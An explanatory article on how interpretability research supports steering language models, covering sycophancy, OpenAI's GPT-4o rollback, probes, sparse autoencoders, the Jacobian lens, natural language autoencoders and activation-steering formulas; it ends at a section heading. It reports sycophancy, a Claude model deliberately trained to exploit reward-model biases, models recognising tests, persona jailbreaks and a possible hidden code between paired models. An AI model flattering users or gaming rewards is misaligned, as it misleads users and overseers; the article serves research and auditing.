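# How Interpretability Research Helps Steer Neural Networks

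## What is steering, and where do prompting and training lack precision?

Steering a neural network means changing its behaviour on purpose, such as making a chatbot answer in French or stop praising every poem a user shows it. A neural network is a long calculation with up to billions of adjustable numbers. A training procedure sets those numbers as it works through a very large amount of data, so nobody programs the network's behaviour line by line. The people who run the procedure usually cannot tell what any one number is for. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), Martin Wattenberg, who studies language models at Harvard, compared this to growing tomatoes, since a gardener can raise a plant by watering and weeding without knowing how it works.

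Interpretability research tries to find out what happens inside a model. For a long time, its methods mostly treated the model as a black box and related inputs to outputs. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes a shift toward studying the internal mechanics. If researchers knew which quantity inside a chatbot represented flattery, developers could steer the chatbot by changing that quantity, instead of searching, as they do today, for a wording or a training set that happens to have the right effect.

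### Inside a transformer

Suppose a user types "I think Sydney is Australia's capital." The capital is Canberra, so a good chatbot corrects the user. A chatbot that agrees because the user seems to want agreement is called sycophantic.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that works on text in small pieces called tokens (words or parts of words). The model splits the Sydney sentence into eight or so tokens and looks up a vector, meaning a list of numbers, for each. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, every vector has 4,096 numbers. The vectors then go through a stack of layers, 32 of them in that model. Each layer has two parts. Its attention heads carry information from earlier positions to later ones, so that the vector at the full stop can take in something about "Sydney" and "Australia". Its MLP (multilayer perceptron) then transforms the vector at each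 position separately. Both parts add their output to what is already there:

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

Layers add to this running vector, called the residual stream, rather than overwriting it, so layer 30 can still use what layer 3 contributed unless a layer in between cancels it. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

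The weights are the numbers that training sets, and they stay the same whatever the user types. An activation is the vector that the network computes at one layer for one piece of input, so "I think Canberra is Australia's capital" produces different activations from the Sydney sentence.

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, traced how a user's opinion affects a model's answer by measuring how much individual components contribute to it. A small number of attention heads carry the opinion early on into the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, and from there it biases the model's retrieval of the answer. Ablating (removing) those heads' contribution substantially reduced sycophancy and left factual accuracy largely intact. A bare "Are you sure?" produces what looks from outside like the same failure, but it acts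 through other heads, which suppress the model's original correct answer.

A developer can change a model's input by prompting, its weights by training, or its activations by activation steering. Activation steering takes place while the model runs, typically by adding a fixed list of numbers, called the steering vector, to the residual stream. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) contrasts this method, which modifies the internal representations directly, with prompting, where the effects of the prompt's tokens spread through the layers and on to later positions.

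### How developers change behaviour now

The easiest way to steer a network is to write instructions in a system prompt, a text that precedes every conversation. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) tested two such prompts against flattery, a mild one that begins "Try to avoid being overly agreeable" and a firmer one that includes "Do not change your answer merely because the user pushes back." A developer can write or delete either one in a minute. But the developer chooses only the words and sees only the replies, and can't tell from the wording how much disagreement "overly" will produce, because that depends on the network.

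Fine-tuning changes an existing model's weights by training it further on chosen examples. To reduce flattery, a developer might collect a thousand conversations in which a user says something false and the assistant politely corrects it. For each one, the training algorithm calculates how a small change in every weight would affect the probability of the desired reply, then adjusts the weights to make that reply more likely. The developer chooses the examples but not the weight changes, and many different changes would fit the same thousand conversations. The model might learn to rely more on facts than on the user's opinion, or to contradict any sentence that starts with "I think". The developer can find out which it learned only by testing it on other inputs.

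Reinforcement learning is even more indirect, because the developer doesn't have to supply an example reply. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes giving the model a prompt, having it write responses, rating them with a set of reward signals, and updating the model to make higher-rated responses more likely. The choice of signals and their weights shape the result.

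OpenAI wrote that document because the process went wrong. On 25 April 2025 it finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model markedly more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. It first patched the system prompt, then began restoring the previous version the next day.

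*Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces how OpenAI's models acquired a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. OpenAI had trained a "Nerdy" personality that users could select, using a reward that favoured answers with creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward scored such answers higher than answers to the same problem without those words. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. OpenAI had applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but during training, creature words increased by nearly the same relative proportion in answers without that prompt. GPT-5.5 had already started training when OpenAI found the cause, so the company resorted to instructing the model not to mention goblins in Codex, its coding tool.

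Goblins are harmless, but a related problem, emergent misalignment, is more serious. It occurs when fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad example makes it misbehave in unrelated situations.

### Four tests of precision

A precise intervention changes the target behaviour by an amount the developer can set, leaves other behaviour unchanged, and has a result the developer can predict. These conditions are hard to meet for a request such as "make the chatbot less flattering".

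**The target changes.** The chatbot should actually flatter less, and a plain instruction does not guarantee even that. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, asked six models contested yes-or-no questions and added a hint of the user's opinion, sometimes towards yes and sometimes towards no. Their score compares how often a model says yes in the two cases:

S = log₁₀ [ P(yes, when the user leans yes) / P(yes, when the user leans no) ]

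A score of 0 means the hint makes no difference, and a score of 1 means the model says yes ten times as often when the user leans toward yes. Telling the models not to be sycophantic lowered the score in some of them but raised it in Llama 4 Scout. The instruction also had the least effect when users sounded most certain, which is when sycophancy was strongest.

A more elaborate prompt with ten worked examples did much better. In the examples, the model considers, among other steps, what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite. For users who sounded certain, Claude Opus 4.6's score dropped from 1.40 to 0.02. The weakness was therefore partly in the particular prompt, and finding a better one took experimentation. Some of the improvement may come from letting the model reason, since the plain instruction allowed only a one-word answer.

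Developers can also misjudge the result of this test by measuring too narrowly. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, trained a model on ethical dilemmas similar to those in one of its evaluations. Misbehaviour fell on that evaluation but not on separate automated audits.

**Other behaviour stays the same.** A less flattering chatbot should still give way when the user is right. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models to hold firm under pressure. They separately measured how often a model drops a correct answer when the user merely objects, and how often it corrects a wrong answer when someone shows it evidence. On a fact-checking dataset, the trained Llama-3.1-8B dropped correct answers 32.9 percentage points less often. It also became worse at accepting evidence, which the first measure alone would not have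 shown. It corrected wrong answers 53.7 points less often when the evidence came as a reference note, and 48.9 points less often when the user presented it as a personal claim.

The damage is not inevitable, since the same training improved both behaviours in the same model on a dataset of questions about obscure people and things. But even when Ma and colleagues trained for both goals at once, they failed to improve the two together in 7 of 16 combinations of model and dataset. Activation steering showed the same trade-off, so intervening on a model's internals does not guarantee a selective change. How much room the model has to reason seems to matter too. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that caving and genuine self-correction behave like a single tendency to change the answer when a model cannot finish its reasoning, but like separate tendencies when it can.

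Prompts can have side effects. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) reports that an instruction against sycophancy often reduced wrong agreement, by up to 6.5 points. But with reasoning switched off, the instruction also changed answers from correct to uncertain, at rates of 21.8% for DeepSeek and 20.9% for Doubao.

**The strength of steering is adjustable.** Someone who shares a first poem may want gentler treatment than someone who is about to submit a grant application. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) points out that prompting has no explicit way to vary the strength of a behaviour continuously. A developer can write "slightly" or "very", but has no reason to expect "slightly" to produce half the effect of "very". The worked-examples prompt that brought Claude Opus 4.6 close to zero made Claude Haiku 4.5, which already tended to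 disagree with users, even more contrarian, with a score of −0.374 where users sounded certain. In reinforcement learning, developers can adjust the relative weights of the reward signals, but they have to train the model further to see the effect of each new setting. With a steering vector, they can multiply the vector by any number and run the model again at once, although in the same evaluation side effects generally grew along with the intended effect.

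**The result is predictable.** A developer should be able to say before launch what a change will do, even in conversations nobody has tried. OpenAI could not do this for GPT-4o. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, and it launched the model. A developer can sometimes predict a result without being able to explain it. For example, someone who has tried a prompt on fifty models has a fair idea of what it will do on the next. There is some evidence that the effects of activation steering can be forecast. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three open models. Side effects were widespread and often lopsided, so that strengthening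 behaviour A could amplify B while strengthening B suppressed A. The researchers could still forecast, before any steering, which side effects would be largest and in which direction.

### Been Kim's case for principles

At the end of 2022, Been Kim, then a research scientist at Google Brain, wrote the essay *Been Kim* for the *Hopes for 2023* issue of The Batch, an AI newsletter. It discusses tools for explaining a model's output. A typical tool takes an image and a classifier and marks the pixels that mattered most for the classification.

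She wrote that many of these tools had behaved in ways their makers did not expect. Some produced indistinguishable explanations for trained and untrained models, so it was unclear what they were explaining. Explanations often changed when a small change to the input left the output the same. They had little causal relationship to the output, and good explanations did not necessarily help people use a model better.

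Kim blamed the way researchers built the tools. They took an "engineering-centric approach: trial and error", guided by intuition, such as the idea that people would find weights for chunks of an image easier to read than weights for single pixels. She considered this useful but insufficient, and compared it with drug development. Drug companies also need trial and error, since they have to test a new medicine in clinical trials whatever the theory predicts. But they also use principles from biology and genetics to design the drug, despite large gaps in what scientists know about the body.

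As an example of such a principle, she cited a University of Tübingen finding that neural networks that classify images respond more to texture than to shape. If an explanation tool highlights the outline of an elephant, someone who knows about this bias will suspect that the model is responding to the skin inside the outline. The finding is about models in general, but it also changes how one should read explanation tools built by other researchers.

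Kim expected science and engineering to inform each other, and did not want science to replace engineering. She recalled that the success of convolutional networks (an image-recognition design) in 2012 prompted theorists to ask why they worked. The drug comparison supports this modest view better than a stronger one, because a drug can work well without a theory. Aspirin was on the market for some seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain. A theory gives a better idea of where to look next and which side effects to expect. Researchers still dispute how much theory AI developers need.

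The essay does not discuss steering, but others later applied its reasoning to it. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* argues that in the GPT-4o episode, better interpretability tools might have let OpenAI's testers trace their vague unease to a concrete change in behaviour and its cause before the launch. This is conjecture, because nobody ran that investigation at the time. Goodfire, an interpretability company, also proposes that developers modify or remove specific mechanisms inside trained models, to move from reacting to problems towards designing behaviour intentionally. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) gives a related reason for the current work of Anthropic's interpretability team, writing that the company increasingly needs interpretability to understand misaligned behaviour, catch it as it happens, and anticipate how training will shape future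 models.

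## How do researchers find a concept inside a network?

To turn a concept such as French up or down inside a network, a developer first has to find it among the activations. Methods range from doing a single subtraction to training a pair of language models for days. Most produce a direction, which is a unit vector in activation space that represents the concept.

### Difference of means

The simplest method compares activations on texts that have the concept with activations on texts that lack it. Suppose a network had three numbers per activation instead of thousands. A researcher runs a few hundred French sentences through it, records the activation at one layer for each, and averages them to get (4, 5, 1). English translations of the same sentences average (1, 1, 1). The difference is

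(4, 5, 1) − (1, 1, 1) = (3, 4, 0)

This vector has length √(3² + 4² + 0²) = 5, and dividing by the length gives the unit direction

v = (3, 4, 0) / 5 = (0.6, 0.8, 0)

To measure how French a new activation is, the researcher multiplies each of its numbers by the matching number in v and adds up the results (the dot product). The average French activation scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 + 0 × 1 = 6.4, and the average English one scores 1.4. The third number doesn't affect the score because it was the same in both languages.

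This method needs only two sets of text. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, uses a variant that needs even less text. The researchers prompt a model with "Tell me about" followed by a concept, record the activation just before the reply, and subtract the average activation for 100 other concepts.

The method picks up every difference between the two sets, including those the researcher didn't intend. Suppose the French sentences came from cookbooks and the English ones from newspapers, and that talk of cooking raises the third number by 2. The French average is then (4, 5, 3), the difference is (3, 4, 2), and the direction becomes roughly (0.56, 0.74, 0.37). An English recipe now scores as more French than an English news report. Translated pairs avoid this mistake, but the researcher has to anticipate it. A network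 may also store several versions of one concept. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* (2026), a plain-language guide to these methods, gives the example of cats in biology, cats as pets and cats as a metaphor, which might have different directions, so an average over pet stories would miss the other two.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Subtracting averages makes sense only if switching a text to French moves the activation in about the same way whatever the text is about. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks generally work like this: concepts correspond to directions, the directions add together, and the length along a direction expresses intensity. As a formula,

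activation ≈ baseline + c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + c₃v₃ + …

where each v is the direction of one concept and each c is the amount of it. In the toy network the baseline is (1, 1, 1), French is v = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and cooking is u = (0, 0, 1). A French recipe is then (1, 1, 1) + 5v + 2u = (4, 5, 3), and a text that mixes French and English might have 2.5v instead of 5v.

If this is right, a developer can change one concept by adding or subtracting its direction, without changing the rest of the sum. Some known concepts do not fit the formula, but most of the methods below assume it holds at least approximately.

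### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a concept from activations. A researcher collects activations, labels each one (French or not French), and trains a weight for every number in the activation, plus a constant b:

probability of French = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the activation, w is the list of weights, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The weights again form a direction. Difference of means depends only on how far apart the averages are, but training a probe can also reduce the weight on a number that varies a lot for unrelated reasons, which often makes the classifier more accurate.

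Once a probe exists, running it takes almost no compute, so developers can apply it to large amounts of text. According to Astral Codex Ten, Anthropic used one to estimate how often its model Claude Mythos Preview recognised that it was being tested, and got figures between 8% and 17%.

But a probe can detect a concept that the network doesn't use to produce its output. Suppose the later layers of the toy network use only the first number to decide which language to write in, but the second number rises and falls with the first. A probe could identify French perfectly from the second number alone, yet a developer who changed that number would not change the output language. High accuracy shows that the activation contains the information, but only an intervention can show whether the network uses it.

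Even the presence of information can mean very little. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analysis found spots in its brain that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because the analysis didn't correct for the number of spots tested. Similarly, probes and several other interpretability methods produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. A random network still computes different activations for different inputs, and a probe can use those differences. Kim made the same complaint about explanation tools in 2022. Meloux and colleagues want researchers to treat each finding as a statistical estimate and test it against explicit alternatives. For a French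 probe, an obvious alternative is that it would work just as well on a random network.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Difference of means and probes can only find concepts that someone has thought of in advance. The obvious place to start listing everything a network represents is its neurons. A neuron is one unit inside an MLP that computes a single number. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron's contribution as that number times one fixed vector, which the MLP adds to the residual stream. If every neuron stood for one concept, a researcher could make the list by going through the neurons one at a time.

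Early attempts to find concepts inside networks were discouraging. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes a neuron in an image model that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using a combination of neurons for each concept. 1,000 neurons can represent at most 1,000 concepts if each concept has its own neuron, but they form 499,500 different pairs.

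When a network represents each concept with a combination of neurons, it can confuse concepts that occur together. Suppose neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". A cat on a chair makes all three fire, and so does a cat eating bread. The code works only if few of the concepts are present at once, which is usually true, since most sentences have nothing to do with cats, chairs or bread. In terms of directions, a space with 4,096 dimensions can hold only 4,096 perpendicular directions, but it can hold far more that are nearly perpendicular and interfere with each other a little.

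*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition. In the toy network, the French direction v = (0.6, 0.8, 0) is perpendicular to (−0.8, 0.6, 0). If that second direction stood for sarcasm, the first two numbers would each respond to both French and sarcasm, even though the network would have only two concepts to fit into two numbers.

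A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo superposition. It is a second network, which a researcher trains on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns an activation a into a much longer list f, with one entry per feature:

f = ReLU(W a + b)

W and b are numbers that training sets, and ReLU replaces every negative entry with zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from the list:

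â = b′ + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction of length 1 that belongs to one feature, and b′ is a baseline, so the decoder has the same form as the linear representation hypothesis. Training minimises

loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term measures how badly the decoder rebuilt the activation. The second penalises the use of features, and the researcher chooses its weight λ. Together they favour accurate descriptions that use few features at a time.

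The French recipe from before, (4, 5, 3), shows why this can recover concepts. With (1, 1, 1) as the baseline, an SAE whose features were the three separate numbers would need amounts of 3, 4 and 2, which sum to 9. An SAE with one feature for French and one for cooking would need 5 and 2, which sum to 7. Both rebuild the activation perfectly, but the second has the lower loss. An SAE can go wrong for the same reason. If French and cooking nearly always occurred together in the training text, merging them into one feature for French recipes would lower the loss further, because a single feature pointing along (3, 4, 2) would need an amount of only √29, or about 5.4.

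Training an SAE requires no labels, so its features have numbers instead of names. To find out what feature 31,207 means, a researcher or a language model looks at the texts on which it is most active and guesses what they have in common. The feature contributes most to the rebuilt activation on those texts, but they are a small and unrepresentative sample of all the texts on which it is active. Astral Codex Ten recounts that a feature researchers took to mean "God" might also respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no apparent connection. Different teams that decomposed the same model also got different features, which raises doubt about whether the features are the model's own concepts.

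SAEs can miss concepts too. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) examined a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit known errors in reward models, the programs that score answers during training. For example, the model put chocolate in recipes. An SAE trained on ordinary text had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the shared idea behind these behaviors, that reward models have biases.

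### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations* introduced the Jacobian lens, which labels activations with words from the model's vocabulary. For any activation, it lists the words that the activation tends to make the model output, next or later.

It starts from small nudges. If a researcher changes one number at layer 10 very slightly, every number at the last layer shifts a little. The Jacobian is the table of these shifts, with one entry for each pair of numbers, so for Llama-3.1-8B it has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. The table depends on the prompt. In a British account of the Napoleonic Wars, to borrow an example from Astral Codex Ten, an activation for "enemy" pushes the model towards "France", though enemies in general have nothing to do with France. Anthropic's researchers therefore average the table over 1,000 prompts, over every position t in a prompt, and over that position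 and all later ones:

J = average of ∂h(last layer, position t′) / ∂h(layer ℓ, position t), for t′ ≥ t

where h is the residual stream. To read an activation h at layer ℓ, they multiply it by J, which estimates its usual effect on the last layer, and then apply the steps the model itself uses there to turn a vector into word probabilities:

word scores = softmax(U · norm(J h))

U is the matrix the model uses to convert a vector into a score for each token. The norm step rescales the vector, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Each row of U × J is a direction in activation space that corresponds to one token, so a researcher can get a direction for "French" without collecting any French text.

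An older method, the logit lens, skips J and applies the last step directly to the middle layers. It works near the end of the network but less well in earlier layers, which represent things differently.

In one test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about an old painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". In the last layers, it showed the rest of "crookedly". The written output contained nothing about arithmetic. The researchers also used the lens's directions to swap one concept for another inside the model, which is a stronger test than only reading the concepts.

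The lens's main weakness is that it misses concepts the model does use, which is the reverse of the problem with probes. When the researchers asked the model to continue a passage set in the past, it wrote in the past tense, but "past" never appeared in the lens. Asking the model when the events took place did make the word appear. The lens's strongest directions never captured more than 10% of an activation's variance, and in roughly the first third of the layers, the readings are mostly noise.

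A list of single tokens is also a crude description. "Prompt injection" (an attack that hides instructions in a document) shows up as two separate entries, and a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three relate. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited, calls the lens an imperfect approximation. But it says the lens or its successors could become a standard tool for auditors, partly because the lens is easier to make than an SAE.

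Some of the noise comes from the averaging. In a short informal note in *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) explain that the original lens weights every position equally, although some positions produce very noisy derivatives. Their version groups similar activations, computes a separate Jacobian for each group, and combines the results with learned weights that mostly discard the bad groups. It showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens.

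### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, also at Anthropic, replaced the list of words with whole paragraphs. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives one activation, inserted where a word would normally go, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to produce the original activation. Training rewards the pair for small errors:

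loss = average of ‖h − reconstructor(description)‖²

The idea is that if an activation can be rebuilt from a description, the description must contain much of the activation's information. The researchers report the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 if it is perfect. If guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the reconstructor reduces it to 3, the fraction is 0.7. The finished autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

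The loss doesn't require readable English, so two copies of a language model could in principle develop a private code. In early experiments, some runs ended in garbled text while the reconstruction kept improving. The researchers now begin by training both models on summaries that Claude wrote, which already gets the fraction to 0.3 or 0.4 and makes the descriptions readable. To check for a hidden code, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points or translated them into French. The reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the plain meaning.

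The main advantage is that researchers don't have to know what to look for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, and suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to look for and find faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer.

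The descriptions also contain made-up claims. For a text on Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentions. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring positions were more likely to be true. The researchers could check only claims about the input text. They usually have no way to check claims about what the model is doing internally, which is a serious problem because those are the interesting ones.

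A verbalizer is itself a capable language model, so it may add inferences that were not in the activation. This makes one of the method's best results harder to interpret. AI agents that used a natural language autoencoder to investigate the reward-exploiting Claude Haiku 3.5 could identify the underlying idea that the SAE had missed, without access to the model's training data. But the verbalizer had started as a copy of that same model, so its weights already contained some knowledge of the biases. The researchers take the result as evidence that the method can draw out such knowledge, which is useful for an audit, but it is unclear how much was in the activation. The result also depended on the layer, since autoencoders trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through the model produced descriptions of individual biases but not of the general idea.

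Computing time is another limit. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, the main phase of training took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs. Writing 500 tokens about every activation is also far too slow for continuous monitoring, which a probe can do.

### The return to single neurons

SAEs, lenses and verbalizers replaced the original plan of reading neurons one by one. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that researchers had given up on that plan too early. The evidence against it had looked strong. Cammarata recalls a 2023 Anthropic study of a small language model in which the median neuron scored 0 out of a possible 14 for interpretability. An OpenAI project he had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

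He also helped find the circuit that introduced many researchers to superposition, in which an image model seemed to spread a car concept across unrelated dog neurons. He now thinks they misread the circuit, because no later part of the network recovers the car concept from that combination of neurons. He thinks the model's last layer was hard to interpret because its architecture was flawed and the tools were weak. In a model with an improved architecture but the same size and training data, he found 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

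His alternative explanation is recursive generalization, in which a neuron develops new uses from old ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which no longer contains "iy". Someone who saw only the end result might call these uses unrelated. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimated that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He warns that the figures depend on how one defines "one thing" and on how many weak activations one counts.

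Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, work they did in Anthropic's Fellows Program, took up three objections that had turned researchers away from neurons:

- A single neuron often fires on unrelated inputs. Shone and Dunlap looked instead at what a neuron adds to the residual stream, and found that it added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for a password-cracking tool and for the author of the fourth Gospel, which seems arbitrary until one notices that the tool is John the Ripper. In both cases the neuron adds "John".
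- Representations seem to change from layer to layer, which would make neurons in different layers hard to compare. When Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of them.
- Facts seem to be spread over many neurons. That is true, in that one usually has to change many neurons before the model gets a fact wrong. But the neurons involved generally stand for concepts related to the fact, so a researcher can still read how the model recalls it.

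The first answer depends partly on the Jacobian lens, which Shone and Dunlap use to read the neurons' outputs, so it may share the lens's trouble with concepts that have no one-word name. It also explains a neuron's effect better than it explains when the neuron fires. Few people who know that a neuron adds "John" would expect it to fire on password crackers.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. From a description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. But the comparison was with random text, and a passage about Colorado is much easier to tell from a random passage than from one about Utah. They also found that few neurons matter at any moment, since removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised Qwen's loss (its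 prediction error) by only 2.9%.

That figure comes from one model with an unusual design. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which routes each token to a few of many small sub-networks called experts, and Goodfire's test left alone one expert that is always on. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with the same 2.9% limit. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if each of those neurons has a clear meaning, no person could read them all for a single word, so automated tools would have to do it.

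Earlier researchers found that explanations of neurons changed with the dataset they used. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether Goodfire's descriptions would remain accurate on gibberish, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. Developers most need reliable explanations for these inputs, but ordinary text contains few of them.

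If neurons are good units for finding concepts, developers would not need to train a second network to get a list of concepts, because each neuron already adds a fixed direction to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap found that these directions steer models about as well as directions from trained methods.

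## How is a concept turned into a control?

To use a direction, such as the one for French, as a control, a developer inserts a few lines of code between two layers. The code edits the activation h that one layer passes to the next. Deleting the code restores the original model.

### Adding, ablating and clamping

Take the French direction from the toy network, v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), and an activation h = (2, 1, 0). The component of h along v is

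h · v = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 2

The three basic interventions all replace h with h + cv. They differ only in how they set the number c.

Adding uses a fixed number, the strength α, whatever the activation is. With α = 3,

h′ = h + αv = (2, 1, 0) + (1.8, 2.4, 0) = (3.8, 3.4, 0)

The component along v rises from 2 to 5. A negative α pushes the activation away from French.

Ablating subtracts the current component, however large it is:

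h′ = h − (h · v)v = (2, 1, 0) − (1.2, 1.6, 0) = (0.8, −0.6, 0)

The component is now 0, but the average English activation in the toy network scored 1.4. The later layers therefore receive an activation that is less French than the ones English text normally produces.

Clamping sets the component to a chosen value k:

h′ = h + (k − h · v)v

With k = 1, the result is (2, 1, 0) − (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1.4, 0.2, 0). With k = 1.4, the component along v would match the English average. To clamp a feature of a sparse autoencoder, a researcher uses the feature's direction d in place of v and its amount f in place of h · v.

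*One Token Can Be Enough* points out that ablation is also an addition, but its coefficient depends on the activation. A fixed addition pushes a sentence that is already French just as hard as an English one. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared the two approaches while steering Qwen3.6-27B towards honesty and compassion. Fixed additions made the text less coherent as their strength rose. Methods that set the push according to the activation's current component along the steering direction shifted activations with more control.

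### Swapping, capping and conditional steering

Swapping exchanges the amounts of two concepts. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic's researchers read how much of each concept an activation contains, exchange the two numbers and leave the rest of the activation alone. Suppose the third number in the toy network stood for German, with direction g = (0, 0, 1). Then

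h′ = h + (b − a)v + (a − b)g, where a = h · v and b = h · g

Here a = 2 and b = 0, so the swap gives (0.8, −0.6, 2), which has as much German as h had French. This formula works for perpendicular directions. If they overlap, a researcher has to solve for both amounts together, because two separate dot products would count the shared part twice.

A swap removes one concept and adds another, and either half alone might be enough to change the answer. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) used 2,400 trials to compare the full swap with only removing the old concept, only adding the new one, and adding a random direction of the same size. The random direction was a control, because a large enough change in any direction can disturb the output. The full swap replaced the answer most cleanly in all five models, and random directions rarely replaced it.

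Capping changes an activation only if its component lies beyond a threshold τ. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) uses it to keep chatbots in their usual role. The axis is a direction that separates a model's default assistant persona from the characters it can play, and some jailbreaks work by telling the model to play a villain. At each chosen layer, the intervention is

h′ = h − min(h · v − τ, 0)v

With τ = 3, the activation (2, 1, 0) becomes (2.6, 1.8, 0), while an activation whose component is already 5 does not change. Despite the name, this version sets a floor on the component. Replacing min with max sets a ceiling.

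The threshold has to come from data. The researchers measured the component in 912,000 responses and tried several percentiles. The 25th, which is roughly the default assistant's average, worked best. But they calibrated the threshold on English. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, measured where Qwen3-32B's ordinary replies lie in 31 languages. Only the English average was above the threshold. In the other 30, the cap would alter even the model's default state, especially in languages with little text on the web. Yoo and colleagues didn't run the cap in those languages, so its effect on the replies is unknown.

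Conditional steering adds a switch m:

h′ = h + mαv, where m = 1 if a probe's output is above a threshold, and 0 otherwise

Capping checks the same direction that it changes, but a developer can also use a probe to check one direction and then change another. To make a chatbot less sycophantic, for example, a developer could train a probe to detect false claims by the user, and subtract the sycophancy direction only when the probe detects one. Users who are right would then get the unsteered model, if the probe is accurate. The probe only has to detect false claims here, so it doesn't matter if it relies on information that the network itself never uses.

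The switch can also be gradual. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) reduces the steering strength when an activation already matches the desired behaviour or when the prompt has little in common with the examples used to build the steering vector. It stops steering altogether if the prompt looks more unusual than every prompt in a reference set.

### Where the technique came from

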